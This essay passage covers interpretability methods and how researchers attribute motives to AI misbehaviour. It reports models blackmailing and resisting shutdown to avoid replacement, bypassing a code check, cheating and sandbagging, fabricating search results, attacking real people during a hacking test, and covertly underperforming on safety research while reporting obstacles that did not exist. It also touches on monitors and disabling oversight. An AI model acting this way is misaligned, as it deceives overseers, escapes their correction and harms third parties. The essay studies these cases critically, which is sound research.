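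Some findings pass the test. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. In another experiment, probes used the model Pythia-160m to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The numbers that the model assigns to words before any further processing accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the randomised ones, and in the final layers the difference was too large to be explained by chance. So the model had learned something about geography in those layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

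The result depends on what the researchers randomise. In the geography experiment, they kept the trained word representations and randomised only the later layers to find out what those layers added. Randomising everything would instead have tested how much the whole model had learned.

### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

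1. The explanation depends on chance, such as which examples the researchers used or how many comparisons they made.
2. The researchers consider only one kind of explanation, and even the best of that kind fits badly.
3. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. The researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another. For example, they find that a probe can read sentiment from the activations and conclude that the network uses it.

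A standard statistical correction would have prevented the false findings about the salmon. Testing a probe on a random network helps expose mismatched claims, because it shows how much the probe can read from a network that has learned nothing. Neither remedy helps much when several explanations fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the available evidence singles it out.

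The paper gives a small example of an explanation that isn't identifiable. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Suppose researchers look for a circuit by switching parts off, which sets them to 0. When either part is off, the other still gives the right output, so A alone and B alone each seem to explain the behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

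The researchers can do better by setting a part to a value it wouldn't normally have. The table shows what happens when X is 0.

| Change | Network's output | Predicted if only A matters | Predicted if only B matters | Predicted if both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both parts predicts every result. Real networks often have spare routes like this, and when researchers disable a part that seemed important, another sometimes takes over. So removing information about ears might not change a network's answers, even if it normally uses ears to recognise cats. In a large network, a spare route may operate only in some contexts, so researchers don't know beforehand which changes would reveal it.

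Sparse autoencoders seem to have a similar problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams mapping the same model's features reported different results, and a feature labelled "God" could turn out to respond to any vaguely religious text.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Researchers can also test an explanation that covers every step from input to output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One algorithm for this has three steps:

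1. Work out whether the first pair matches.
2. Work out whether the second pair matches.
3. Answer yes if the two results are the same.

A network that gives the right answers might follow this algorithm or do something quite different. To find out, researchers can change an intermediate result. Suppose the first pair is two squares and the second is a circle and a star. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. If researchers replaced the result of step 2 with "matches", the algorithm would answer yes, even though the objects hadn't changed.

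The researchers then try to make the same change in the network. They run it on another input, whose second pair does match, and copy the activations that supposedly hold the result of step 2. Then they run it on the original input and insert the copied activations partway through. If the network uses this algorithm, it should now answer yes. An answer of no would contradict the explanation, or at least the claim about where the network holds that result.

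This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. If the two agree for every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of changing the network's parts.

Networks rarely keep each intermediate result in its own group of neurons. Before making a swap, researchers therefore convert the activations h into an equally long list of new numbers, φ(h), using a function called an alignment map. They choose some of the new numbers to represent the result of step 2, replace those with the corresponding numbers from the other input, and convert the list back into activations:

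new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the chosen numbers replaced).

The map must be reversible, so that the conversion loses no information. Researchers usually find it by training, adjusting φ until the network's answers after swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

In earlier work, Geiger and others studied a network trained on the task with pairs. They found that no groups of its neurons corresponded to the algorithm's intermediate results, but a simple linear map, which in effect rotated the activations, revealed them. This looks like strong evidence that the network uses the algorithm, provided that the map finds these results in the network rather than adding them.

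### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that agreement after swaps means nothing if researchers may use any alignment map they like. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
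3. At every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network, for swaps between possible inputs. This includes both an algorithm that compares the pairs one at a time and much stranger algorithms.

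Roughly, this is possible because the map can compute the algorithm itself. The input can be recovered exactly from the activations, by the second assumption, so a sufficiently complicated map can calculate the result of each step of the algorithm and store it in the new numbers. After a swap, the map has to convert the altered numbers back into activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, and such activations exist by the third assumption. The network only has to supply information about the input and respond to the activations it receives.

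The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested works out whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then answers with the other person's name.

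Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy when the maps were complex. These untrained models couldn't do the task, so they can't have been using the algorithm. They also didn't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem is wider in practice than the theorem alone implies. A small random network reached more than 80% on the task with pairs.

With complex maps, the network trained on the task with pairs showed nearly perfect agreement with the algorithm, whichever layer the swap was in. With linear maps, it agreed much less often when the swap was in the third layer than when it was earlier, so a researcher using only linear maps might conclude that the network holds the intermediate results in its early layers.

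The researchers couldn't train a map that matched the network for pairs to an algorithm that copies the first object and works out everything else in one step. Accuracy stayed near 50% even with complex maps, which they attribute to the maps still not being complex enough. In the task with names, the maps worked on new sentences but did badly when those sentences contained names the maps hadn't been trained on. If the maps had found a general rule about who gives what to whom, changing the names shouldn't have mattered.

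### Could a rock run a program?

Philosophers had already debated a similar problem about ordinary objects. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of machine that moves from one state to another according to fixed rules. Suppose an automaton switches between "on" and "off" once a minute. A rock in the sun also changes from minute to minute, as it warms up and its atoms move. If we label its state in the first minute "on", its state in the second "off", and so on, the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton. With different labels, it would match any other automaton. If this is all it takes to run a program, we learn nothing about the brain by saying that it runs one.

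David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the labels describe only what the rock did, not what it would have done had it started in a different state. A real switch would have been on in the second minute if it had been off in the first. Chalmers also required the automaton's states to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the object, with the right causal relations between the parts. A rock labelled minute by minute doesn't meet this condition.

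Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the theorem by Sutter and colleagues is a stronger version of Putnam's argument. Interchange interventions test what would have happened if an intermediate result had been different, which is the kind of evidence Chalmers asked for. Putnam's rock would fail these tests, but a network passes them if the map between the network and the algorithm can be as complicated as we like. So requiring the right counterfactuals isn't enough without limits on the map.

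Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm. Someone with the map could use it to control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they say that not every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do with new inputs. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces by following the three steps, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A map built around the inputs that researchers have already tried gives no reason to expect the network to follow the algorithm on new ones.

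### Restricting the map

A natural response is to allow only linear maps. The next layer of a network can easily use information in linear form, so this is a plausible place to look for what the network uses. Linear maps were also more informative in the Pythia experiments. The largest of these models began to master the task with names after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map agreed with the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began, whereas agreement with a linear map rose roughly along with the model's performance.

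Restricting the maps to linear ones still makes an assumption about how networks store information. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have stored them in a form that linear maps can't separate. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for an intermediate result in a large pretrained language model, but researchers who use only linear maps would be unlikely to find one. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust the linear results but said they couldn't justify this formally. In some cases, the linear map gave higher accuracy than the model alone, which suggests that part of the ability came from the map.

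Researchers can also judge an explanation by how useful it is, especially for predicting new behaviour. In one study, language models had to say whether a price lay between two numbers. Researchers used linear maps to find the relevant intermediate results, which helped them predict when the models would succeed on variations, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. This is better evidence than agreement on familiar inputs, because a map that had only memorised those inputs would probably have failed on the variations. But usefulness also needs to be compared with that of an explanation of a random network. If that explanation would have been just as useful, the success is weak evidence of what the trained network does.

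Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose defining mechanistic interpretability as explaining the network itself, leaving aside the software around it. Their definition also requires explanations to be falsifiable, to refer to things that really exist in the network, and to trace the causes step by step. They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's as well. For example, two pupils may both calculate that 12 × 15 is 180, one by adding 120 and 60 and the other by doubling 90. An explanation of the second pupil's answer that described the first pupil's method would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

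This is a sensible standard, but adopting it doesn't show that any particular explanation meets it or remove the difficulty that Sutter and colleagues found. To check whether the steps match, researchers need a map from activations to steps, and with an unrestricted map they can make almost any steps match. Someone who claims that a network uses an algorithm should therefore specify which maps they will allow before looking at the results. The claim can then fail, though only as a claim about the algorithm and the maps together, as in Meehl's example of the anxious students.

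Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that every method relies on assumptions of this kind. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that features are linear and that few are active at once. They also think the whole project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The conjecture would be hard to refute, because a failure to understand one network might only mean that researchers need better tools.

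### Settling for less than full understanding

Complete understanding is no longer the main goal of some leading teams. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems where it could measure practical progress.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, was more hopeful that networks could be fully understood. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which had seemed to show that networks pack unrelated concepts together. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointy objects. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He estimates that about 70% of a random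 sample of 500 neurons from the language model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

TheZvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but warns that the old and new figures aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that researchers can be sure they have found everything a neuron does, since it may have a different role in combination with others. A neuron's apparent meaning can also change with the examples researchers choose. Even a neuron with a single clear meaning may be unnecessary to the network, as the experiments on class selectivity showed.

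Anthropic's team has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now concentrates on safety research that could be useful immediately or within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while the need to understand at least some of what happens inside has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its chain of thought may reveal less. Anthropic also has to investigate cases in which its models have acted harmfully, including by attacking real computer systems.

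Lindsey is more optimistic about tools that translate activations into ordinary language. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. These tools did not help predict the effects of prompt edits in tests by Karvonen and colleagues, but monitors have a different task, which is to raise the alarm more often when a model is misbehaving than when it isn't. Researchers can measure that on cases where they already know what the model did.

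## Attributing motives to an AI system

A monitor can catch a model misbehaving without revealing what the model was trying to do. Suppose a model deletes code that oversees its actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that the model might only have been trying to speed up a slow program. If so, a simple filter that blocks deletions until a user approves them should be enough. But if the model was trying to escape oversight, it would look for a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger, more expensive protection.

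The deletion fits both motives, so it can't show which one the system had. The essay describes a pair of examples that researchers built to practise on this problem. In one, a model has to repay a friend, but it also has instructions to send money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. For the other, the researchers took a run in which a model had simply repaid the friend, and then they changed his address to the wrong one throughout the record. Both records show money going to the wrong address, but only the first model appears to have sent it there on purpose.

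The essay calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew that the action went against what the user wanted, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. These definitions concern what the system knew, which is different from what it was aiming at.

### When an outcome is intended

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a definition of intention that investigators can test. Suppose an agent does a, which causes an outcome o. The agent intended o if guaranteeing that another action, a′, would also cause o would have made a′ just as good for the agent:

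value of a′ with o guaranteed ≥ value of a.

Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She would be just as happy not to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Similarly, Sally opened the window to make Frank comfortable if she would have been just as happy to leave it shut had he been certain to be comfortable anyway.

The definition separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to collect the insurance but not to destroy the car. A model could likewise knowingly harm someone, and so be misaligned in the essay's sense, without intending the harm.

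The simple definition can fail when someone acts for several reasons at once, as people often do and as Kimi seemed to when it warned investors about surveillance. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, so that donating is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she is guaranteed one of the benefits anyway, keeping her money is worth 4, which is still less than donating, so the simple definition implies that she intended none of them. But keeping her money is worth 8, more than donating, if she is guaranteed two.

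Under the refined definition, an outcome is intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would together make the other action just as good, and no smaller part of that set would be enough. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a set. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives but doesn't care about, is not intended, because any set that includes it would work equally well without it.

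A system can also intend the steps towards its goal. A robot that has to fetch coffee might resist being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. If it were certain to stay on anyway, it would have no reason to resist. By this definition, it intends to stay on, even if its only goal is to fetch coffee.

Like Dennett's intentional stance, the definition can be applied to behaviour alone, but only if the agent meets the demanding condition of being robustly optimal, meaning that it would still choose the best action for its goals after a relevant change in its circumstances. Ward and colleagues show that the behavioural test then gives the same result as a test based on the agent's own beliefs and goals. Language models often respond differently to the same prompt, and a model might overlook a guarantee or not believe it. Continuing as before therefore doesn't prove that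 the guaranteed outcome was unimportant to the model.

### Apes that seemed to talk

Researchers misjudged the minds of animals long before chatbots existed. In the early 20th century, a horse called Clever Hans astonished crowds by stamping his hoof to answer arithmetic problems, but his trainer was unknowingly cueing him.

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned to use 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She might have been making a new name from familiar words, or she might have been signing about the water and then about the bird, and a single anecdote isn't enough to tell which.

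The psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to another chimpanzee, whom he named Nim Chimpsky, and at first hoped that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. When Terrace recorded Nim's interactions with his trainers and analysed them statistically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs, much as Hans's trainer had prompted him. Terrace also considered the more mundane explanation that chimpanzees produce signs for things they like, in almost any order, until they get a treat. Nim's famous "sentence" of 16 signs fits this explanation well, because it used only five different signs, including "give", "orange" and "me", and repeated most of them several times.

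*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, was repeating the mistakes of the ape-language studies. It found that researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, often left out control conditions, and seldom stated a null hypothesis, meaning a more mundane explanation that the evidence would have to rule out. Researchers also used mentalistic language that went beyond their evidence. One paper said its transcripts made it clear that models "understand that they are scheming", which assumes that a chain of thought reveals what a model understands.

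In one kind of experiment, the prompt told a model to achieve a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, "at all costs". The model then received information that its developers wanted something else and that it could disable an oversight mechanism. Some models disabled it. The instruction may have worked like the trainers' prompts to Nim, and an obvious null hypothesis is that the models were following it too literally. Researchers need to run the same test without the instruction before concluding that a model had a goal of its own.

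Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems might scheme. They point out that training can reward something other than what developers intended, and that the text that models learn from is full of human plots and deceptions. But they argue that the experiments were too weak to support strong claims either way.

The comparison with ape language research is more convincing about methods than about what researchers will find in models. Chimpanzees' failure to learn language is not evidence about what language models do. Researchers can also add the missing controls much more easily for a model than for Washoe, whom the Gardners could raise only once. A single transcript can refute the claim that models never behave in some way, but it can't show how often they do or why.

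### A lazy model

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model did something harmful or suspicious. Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda developed a two-step method for it in 2026. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about its motives. They then test predictions from these hypotheses, mainly by changing the prompt or the task.

The chain of thought is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. In the funding-email study, the motive that appeared most often in Kimi's chain of thought was not the one with the largest effect. But investigators who ignored the chain of thought might never think of the right explanation. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 deceived users in one test to be consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had made up and attributed to it. The other models they studied did not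 do this.

Nobody knows the true motive in such cases, so the researchers rely on independent experiments that point to the same conclusion, according to *Model Incrimination*, a summary of the work. Their investigation of apparent laziness in Kimi K2 Thinking is an example.

Kimi had to add an automatic check to a software library that stopped anyone from saving changes to the code while it contained a certain kind of error. The library already had many such errors, so the new check blocked Kimi's own changes. Kimi could either fix all the errors first or break its instructions and get its changes through without fixing them. It broke its instructions in 13% of runs. Its chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

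The researchers tested whether Kimi was avoiding the effort of fixing the errors or mistakenly thought it wasn't supposed to fix them. Kimi took the shortcut steadily less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as would be expected if it was avoiding effort.

However, this result doesn't separate the two hypotheses very well. A model that misunderstood its task might also conclude that the job included fixing five errors but not hundreds. The researchers therefore ran a second test, asking Kimi about the situation in the third person, as if someone else had to decide what to do. If Kimi had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors, but it never did.

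Together, the results are good evidence that Kimi was avoiding the work, but they don't show whether it knew that the user would disapprove. If it did, the shortcut would be misalignment in the essay's sense. The researchers reasoned that if Kimi knew, it would try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would reveal the shortcut. A model with something to hide should therefore choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing all the errors, but Kimi showed no such tendency.

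Finding no concealment is weak evidence that Kimi had nothing to hide. Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of reviews, or known that the user would disapprove but been unwilling to hide what it did. Suppose the experiment had a 30% chance of detecting concealment if Kimi knew it was doing wrong, and a 5% chance of a false positive if it didn't. The likelihood ratio for finding no concealment is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that Kimi knew would lower that estimate only to about 42%.

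A positive control would make the result more informative. The researchers could instruct a model to take the shortcut and hide it, then check whether it chose the narrow review. If the experiment detected 90% of knowing violations, finding no concealment would lower the 50% probability of a knowing violation to about 10%. But a model that hides things when told to might not hide them the same way when acting on its own.

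The essay argues that when a prediction fails, the experiment was probably badly designed. It therefore recommends changing one's mind very little, unless there is strong reason to think the experiment would have worked if the hypothesis were true. This is sensible for a new kind of experiment, but it also allows the "heads I win, tails you lose" reasoning that Meehl complained about. Positive controls guard against such reasoning, because checking beforehand that the experiment can detect the motive makes a failed prediction harder to excuse.

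### Blackmail and shutdown

Self-preservation is the motive that has attracted the most attention. In a well-known test, a model learns that a company plans to replace it and has the chance to blackmail an employee. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Hopman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed the employee in 86% of runs. The prompt instructed the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed this instruction, the rate fell to 18%.

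The instruction clearly made a large difference, so the 86% is a poor guide to how Claude would have behaved without it. That doesn't rule out self-preservation as the motive, because a model with some tendency to protect itself might act on that tendency only when the prompt highlights the threat, as this instruction did. The remaining 18% also needs an explanation.

Another finding in the essay bears more directly on the motive. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed anyone. This suggests that those sentences didn't cause the behaviour, though something the model never wrote down could have. Ward and colleagues' definition suggests a further test, which is to guarantee that the model will stay in use whatever it does. If it blackmails people to avoid being replaced, it should then stop.

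The high rates come from older models. *From 8B to Frontier*, which tested 22 models from nine developers, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have substantially reduced such behaviour in newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. The study's author says the latest models seem very good at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

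Researchers have disagreed more openly about models that prevent their own shutdown. In the test that started the dispute, a model solving mathematics problems is told that it will be shut down before it can finish. Some models prevented the shutdown, sometimes despite instructions to allow it.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda blamed the models' resistance to shutdown on unclear priorities. The models were told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared in their tests, even if the models also read that they would be erased and replaced by a newer one. The models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. A strong drive to survive should have produced some resistance in these cases.

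Palisade Research, which first reported the behaviour, also tried clearer instructions but still found resistance in some models. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their version of the test and found that it worked less well than their own wording. They took this as further evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. It also shows that users could be wrong to think their instructions are clear.

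Critics replied that the two explanations are compatible. If a model resists shutdown in order to finish its task, it behaves like the robot that resists being switched off because it could no longer fetch the coffee. Unclear instructions explain why the task took priority over the shutdown, but not why the model resisted at all. Resisting makes sense only if staying on helped it finish. The critics worry that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on and keep control of what it needs; they had never claimed that models value survival for its own sake.

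Defenders of the first explanation mostly accept this but think it matters where the goal comes from. If a model resists shutdown only to complete a task a user gave it, the user can add that obeying a shutdown comes first. A goal the model brought to every conversation would be much harder to control. The critics answer that nobody can list every harmful step that might help with a task, so forbidding them one at a time won't be enough.

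Researchers could partly test this last disagreement by telling a model that the user's wishes always come first, without mentioning shutdown, and seeing whether it still resists being shut down. If a general instruction worked across many tasks, that would favour the defenders, but if each harmful step needed its own prohibition, that would favour the critics.

### Ten benign explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases, including the blackmail and shutdown results, in which alarming behaviour had what the essay considers a benign explanation. In another of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when its real ones contained defamatory claims about Anthropic. It seemed to be deceiving the user to protect the company, and few people would have guessed otherwise from the behaviour. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had treated the claims as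 an attempt to manipulate it through planted text, which its training had taught it to ignore.

Such cases show that alarm can be misplaced and that the real cause may be one nobody would consider when explaining a person's behaviour. But the essay's cases were chosen to make this point, so they can't be used to estimate how often alarming behaviour is harmless. Ten benign cases would be most of 12 investigations but only a tenth of 100. Half of the ten also come from the same small group of researchers, including Singh, Rajamanoharan and Nanda.

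Anthropic traced Claude Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions to an excessive drive to complete the user's task, which outweighed the risks. Gemini models sometimes recognised that a test was designed to detect a particular kind of misbehaviour and then deliberately misbehaved. Neither finding suggests hidden hostility, but both behaviours could still harm users.

In other cases the evidence doesn't rule out a worse motive. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general, and it often cheated by putting the answers to the practice questions in the prompt. When it had to state after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. The essay concludes that the original behaviour was poor judgement. But a model that knew it was cheating might also have stopped once it had to report on itself.

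Another of the ten is R1's deliberately low score in arithmetic, which the researchers traced to R1 misunderstanding what the user wanted. They obtained similar results with OpenAI's o3. In the discussion of *Why did my model do that*, a commenter strongly disagreed that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour. The researchers replied that they were less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full chain of thought, and that they regretted wording their conclusion so strongly.

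### When the target was real

An incident in July 2026 is harder to explain away. The UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues had written their critique of scheming research, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model attempted a cyberattack on real people who were not involved. It had called them "personas", so a natural explanation was that it believed they were simulated.

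Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model attacked its main target because it thought the person was simulated. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added strong evidence that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue in a simulated environment, where it could do no harm. If that was why it had attacked, the new evidence should have made it stop.

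Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every run, even after the researchers had made as many as 16 such changes to the summary. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the situation instead of letting it continue. After about four changes, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. So it could draw the right conclusion when asked, but did not act on it.

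An explicit section telling the model not to attack had much more effect. With this section added to the 16 changes, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. This fits the shutdown results, where a clear instruction also made a large difference, though the model sometimes ignored the instruction not to attack.

The model's reasons for thinking that its target was simulated were also poor. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that an AI agent was running the person's software project because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same instructions, so they were no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared, including less capable ones. All the invalid arguments they observed favoured the conclusion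 that the person was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They think the model's conclusions were biased towards whatever would let it finish its task acceptably. If so, the explanation "it attacked because it thought the target was simulated" may reverse cause and effect, since the wish to carry on could have produced the belief. The one-sided errors are good evidence of bias. The evidence that completing the task was the underlying motive is more indirect, and the researchers say they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to confirm it.

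By Ward and colleagues' definition, Mythos 5 probably didn't intend to harm anyone, because it would presumably have had no reason to carry out the attack if it could have completed its task another way. The harm was more like the destruction of Alice's car, a side effect that did not deter the agent. This is little comfort to the people it targeted, and developers still have reason to worry about a model that causes harm without intending to.

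The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is also relevant to the laziness case. Kimi advised fixing the errors when asked about the situation in the third person, and the researchers inferred that it hadn't misunderstood its own task. But a model may judge a situation correctly when someone asks about it and fail to make the same judgement in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may affect a model's behaviour differently in the two situations. If that is true of Kimi, its advice is weaker evidence of what it knew while taking the shortcut.

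The motive for good behaviour can be as unclear as the motive for bad behaviour. The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tests, each with an opportunity to attack outsiders. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's chain of thought mostly referred to practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task. If these reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack when the obstacles are smaller, while Opus 5.5 might not. However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which could account for some of their restraint.

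### A correlate without a cause

In November 2026, OpenAI published "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", about the model GPT-6 Astra. Researchers at the company had noticed that when they used the model for AI safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. This looked like the sabotage that some safety researchers had long feared.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with pairs of coding tasks that were technically the same. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, presenting one task as safety research and the other as work on improving AI capabilities (IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*). Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and 16% in the capabilities versions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

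The researchers then looked for anything in Astra's chain of thought that could explain the gap of six percentage points. The gap fell to 5 points when they excluded runs in which Astra openly refused, and only to 4.7 when they also excluded runs in which it explicitly decided to withhold help without saying so. Excluding every run with even a brief ethical doubt reduced the gap to 0.75 points.

The doubts are therefore closely associated with the poor work, but the researchers did not assign them at random, so the comparison doesn't prove that the doubts caused it. A change to the instructions gives better evidence. When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half, as one would expect if excessive caution was reducing its effort.

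OpenAI also looked for the cause in Astra's training. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards high-scoring responses. One automatic grader tended to score covert underperformance higher than both open refusal and full help, but the researchers couldn't establish that this caused the gap. They also suspected a dataset from another stage of training. Subtracting its effect from the finished model's weights closed the gap, but further experiments did not show that the dataset alone could explain the behaviour.

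People drew different conclusions from the same findings. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi calls silently sabotaging safety research perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do. The article also quotes Marcus Williams, who said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Williams thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra finds the tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly.

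"Sabotage" may still be the right word for some of what Astra did, even if Williams is right about its motive. In one experiment on training models to evade monitoring, Astra reasoned that repairing some code might help the experiment continue, so it withheld the repair and didn't tell the researcher. Astra appears to have intended to hinder the experiment, but it could have done so because it thought the experiment was dangerous, not because it wanted future models to escape oversight. OpenAI found no sign of the second motive in Astra's reasoning but could not rule out motives the model never wrote down.

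## What one case can show about causes

Suppose OpenAI had proved that GPT-6 Astra withheld one repair because it judged the experiment dangerous. Proving this singular causal claim, that one event caused another on one occasion, would not establish the causal rule that Astra withholds help whenever it judges an experiment dangerous. A causal rule is a general claim that events of one kind cause or promote events of another kind.

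People easily move from explaining one event to assuming a general rule. "Leo shouted because Ana corrected him" describes one meeting, but someone who hears it will probably expect Leo to shout the next time Ana corrects him. To check the explanation, we would need to know what Leo would have done in that meeting if Ana had kept quiet, which, as Holland pointed out, nobody can observe. We would need to look at other meetings to check the rule that Leo shouts when Ana corrects him.

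### Learning a cause from one experiment

The Scottish philosopher David Hume is best known for the view that people learn about causes from repetition. After seeing one kind of event follow another many times, we expect the second whenever we see the first. But in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he wrote that we can learn a particular cause "merely by one experiment", as long as we use good judgement and carefully remove everything irrelevant.

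For example, a gardener rubs an unfamiliar leaf on her left arm and a clean cloth on her right, and only her left arm comes out in a rash. She will blame the leaf. This is hard to square with Hume's theory that causal beliefs come from habit, because a single instance can't form a habit. His answer was that she already has the habit. Millions of past experiences have taught her that "like objects, plac'd in like circumstances, will always produce like effects", and the experiment only gives her a new case to apply this to.

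By the same principle, the leaf should cause a rash again in similar circumstances, but the gardener can't tell from her experiment which circumstances have to be similar. Her skin may be unusually sensitive, or the leaf may irritate skin only when it is wet.

In 1843 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill turned the idea of a careful experiment into a rule that he called the method of difference. Suppose an outcome occurs in one case and not in another, and the two cases are the same except for one circumstance, which is present only in the first. Then that circumstance is the cause of the outcome, or a necessary part of the cause. (Mill also allowed for its being an effect, if we don't know which came first.) In symbols, where a, b and c are outcomes:

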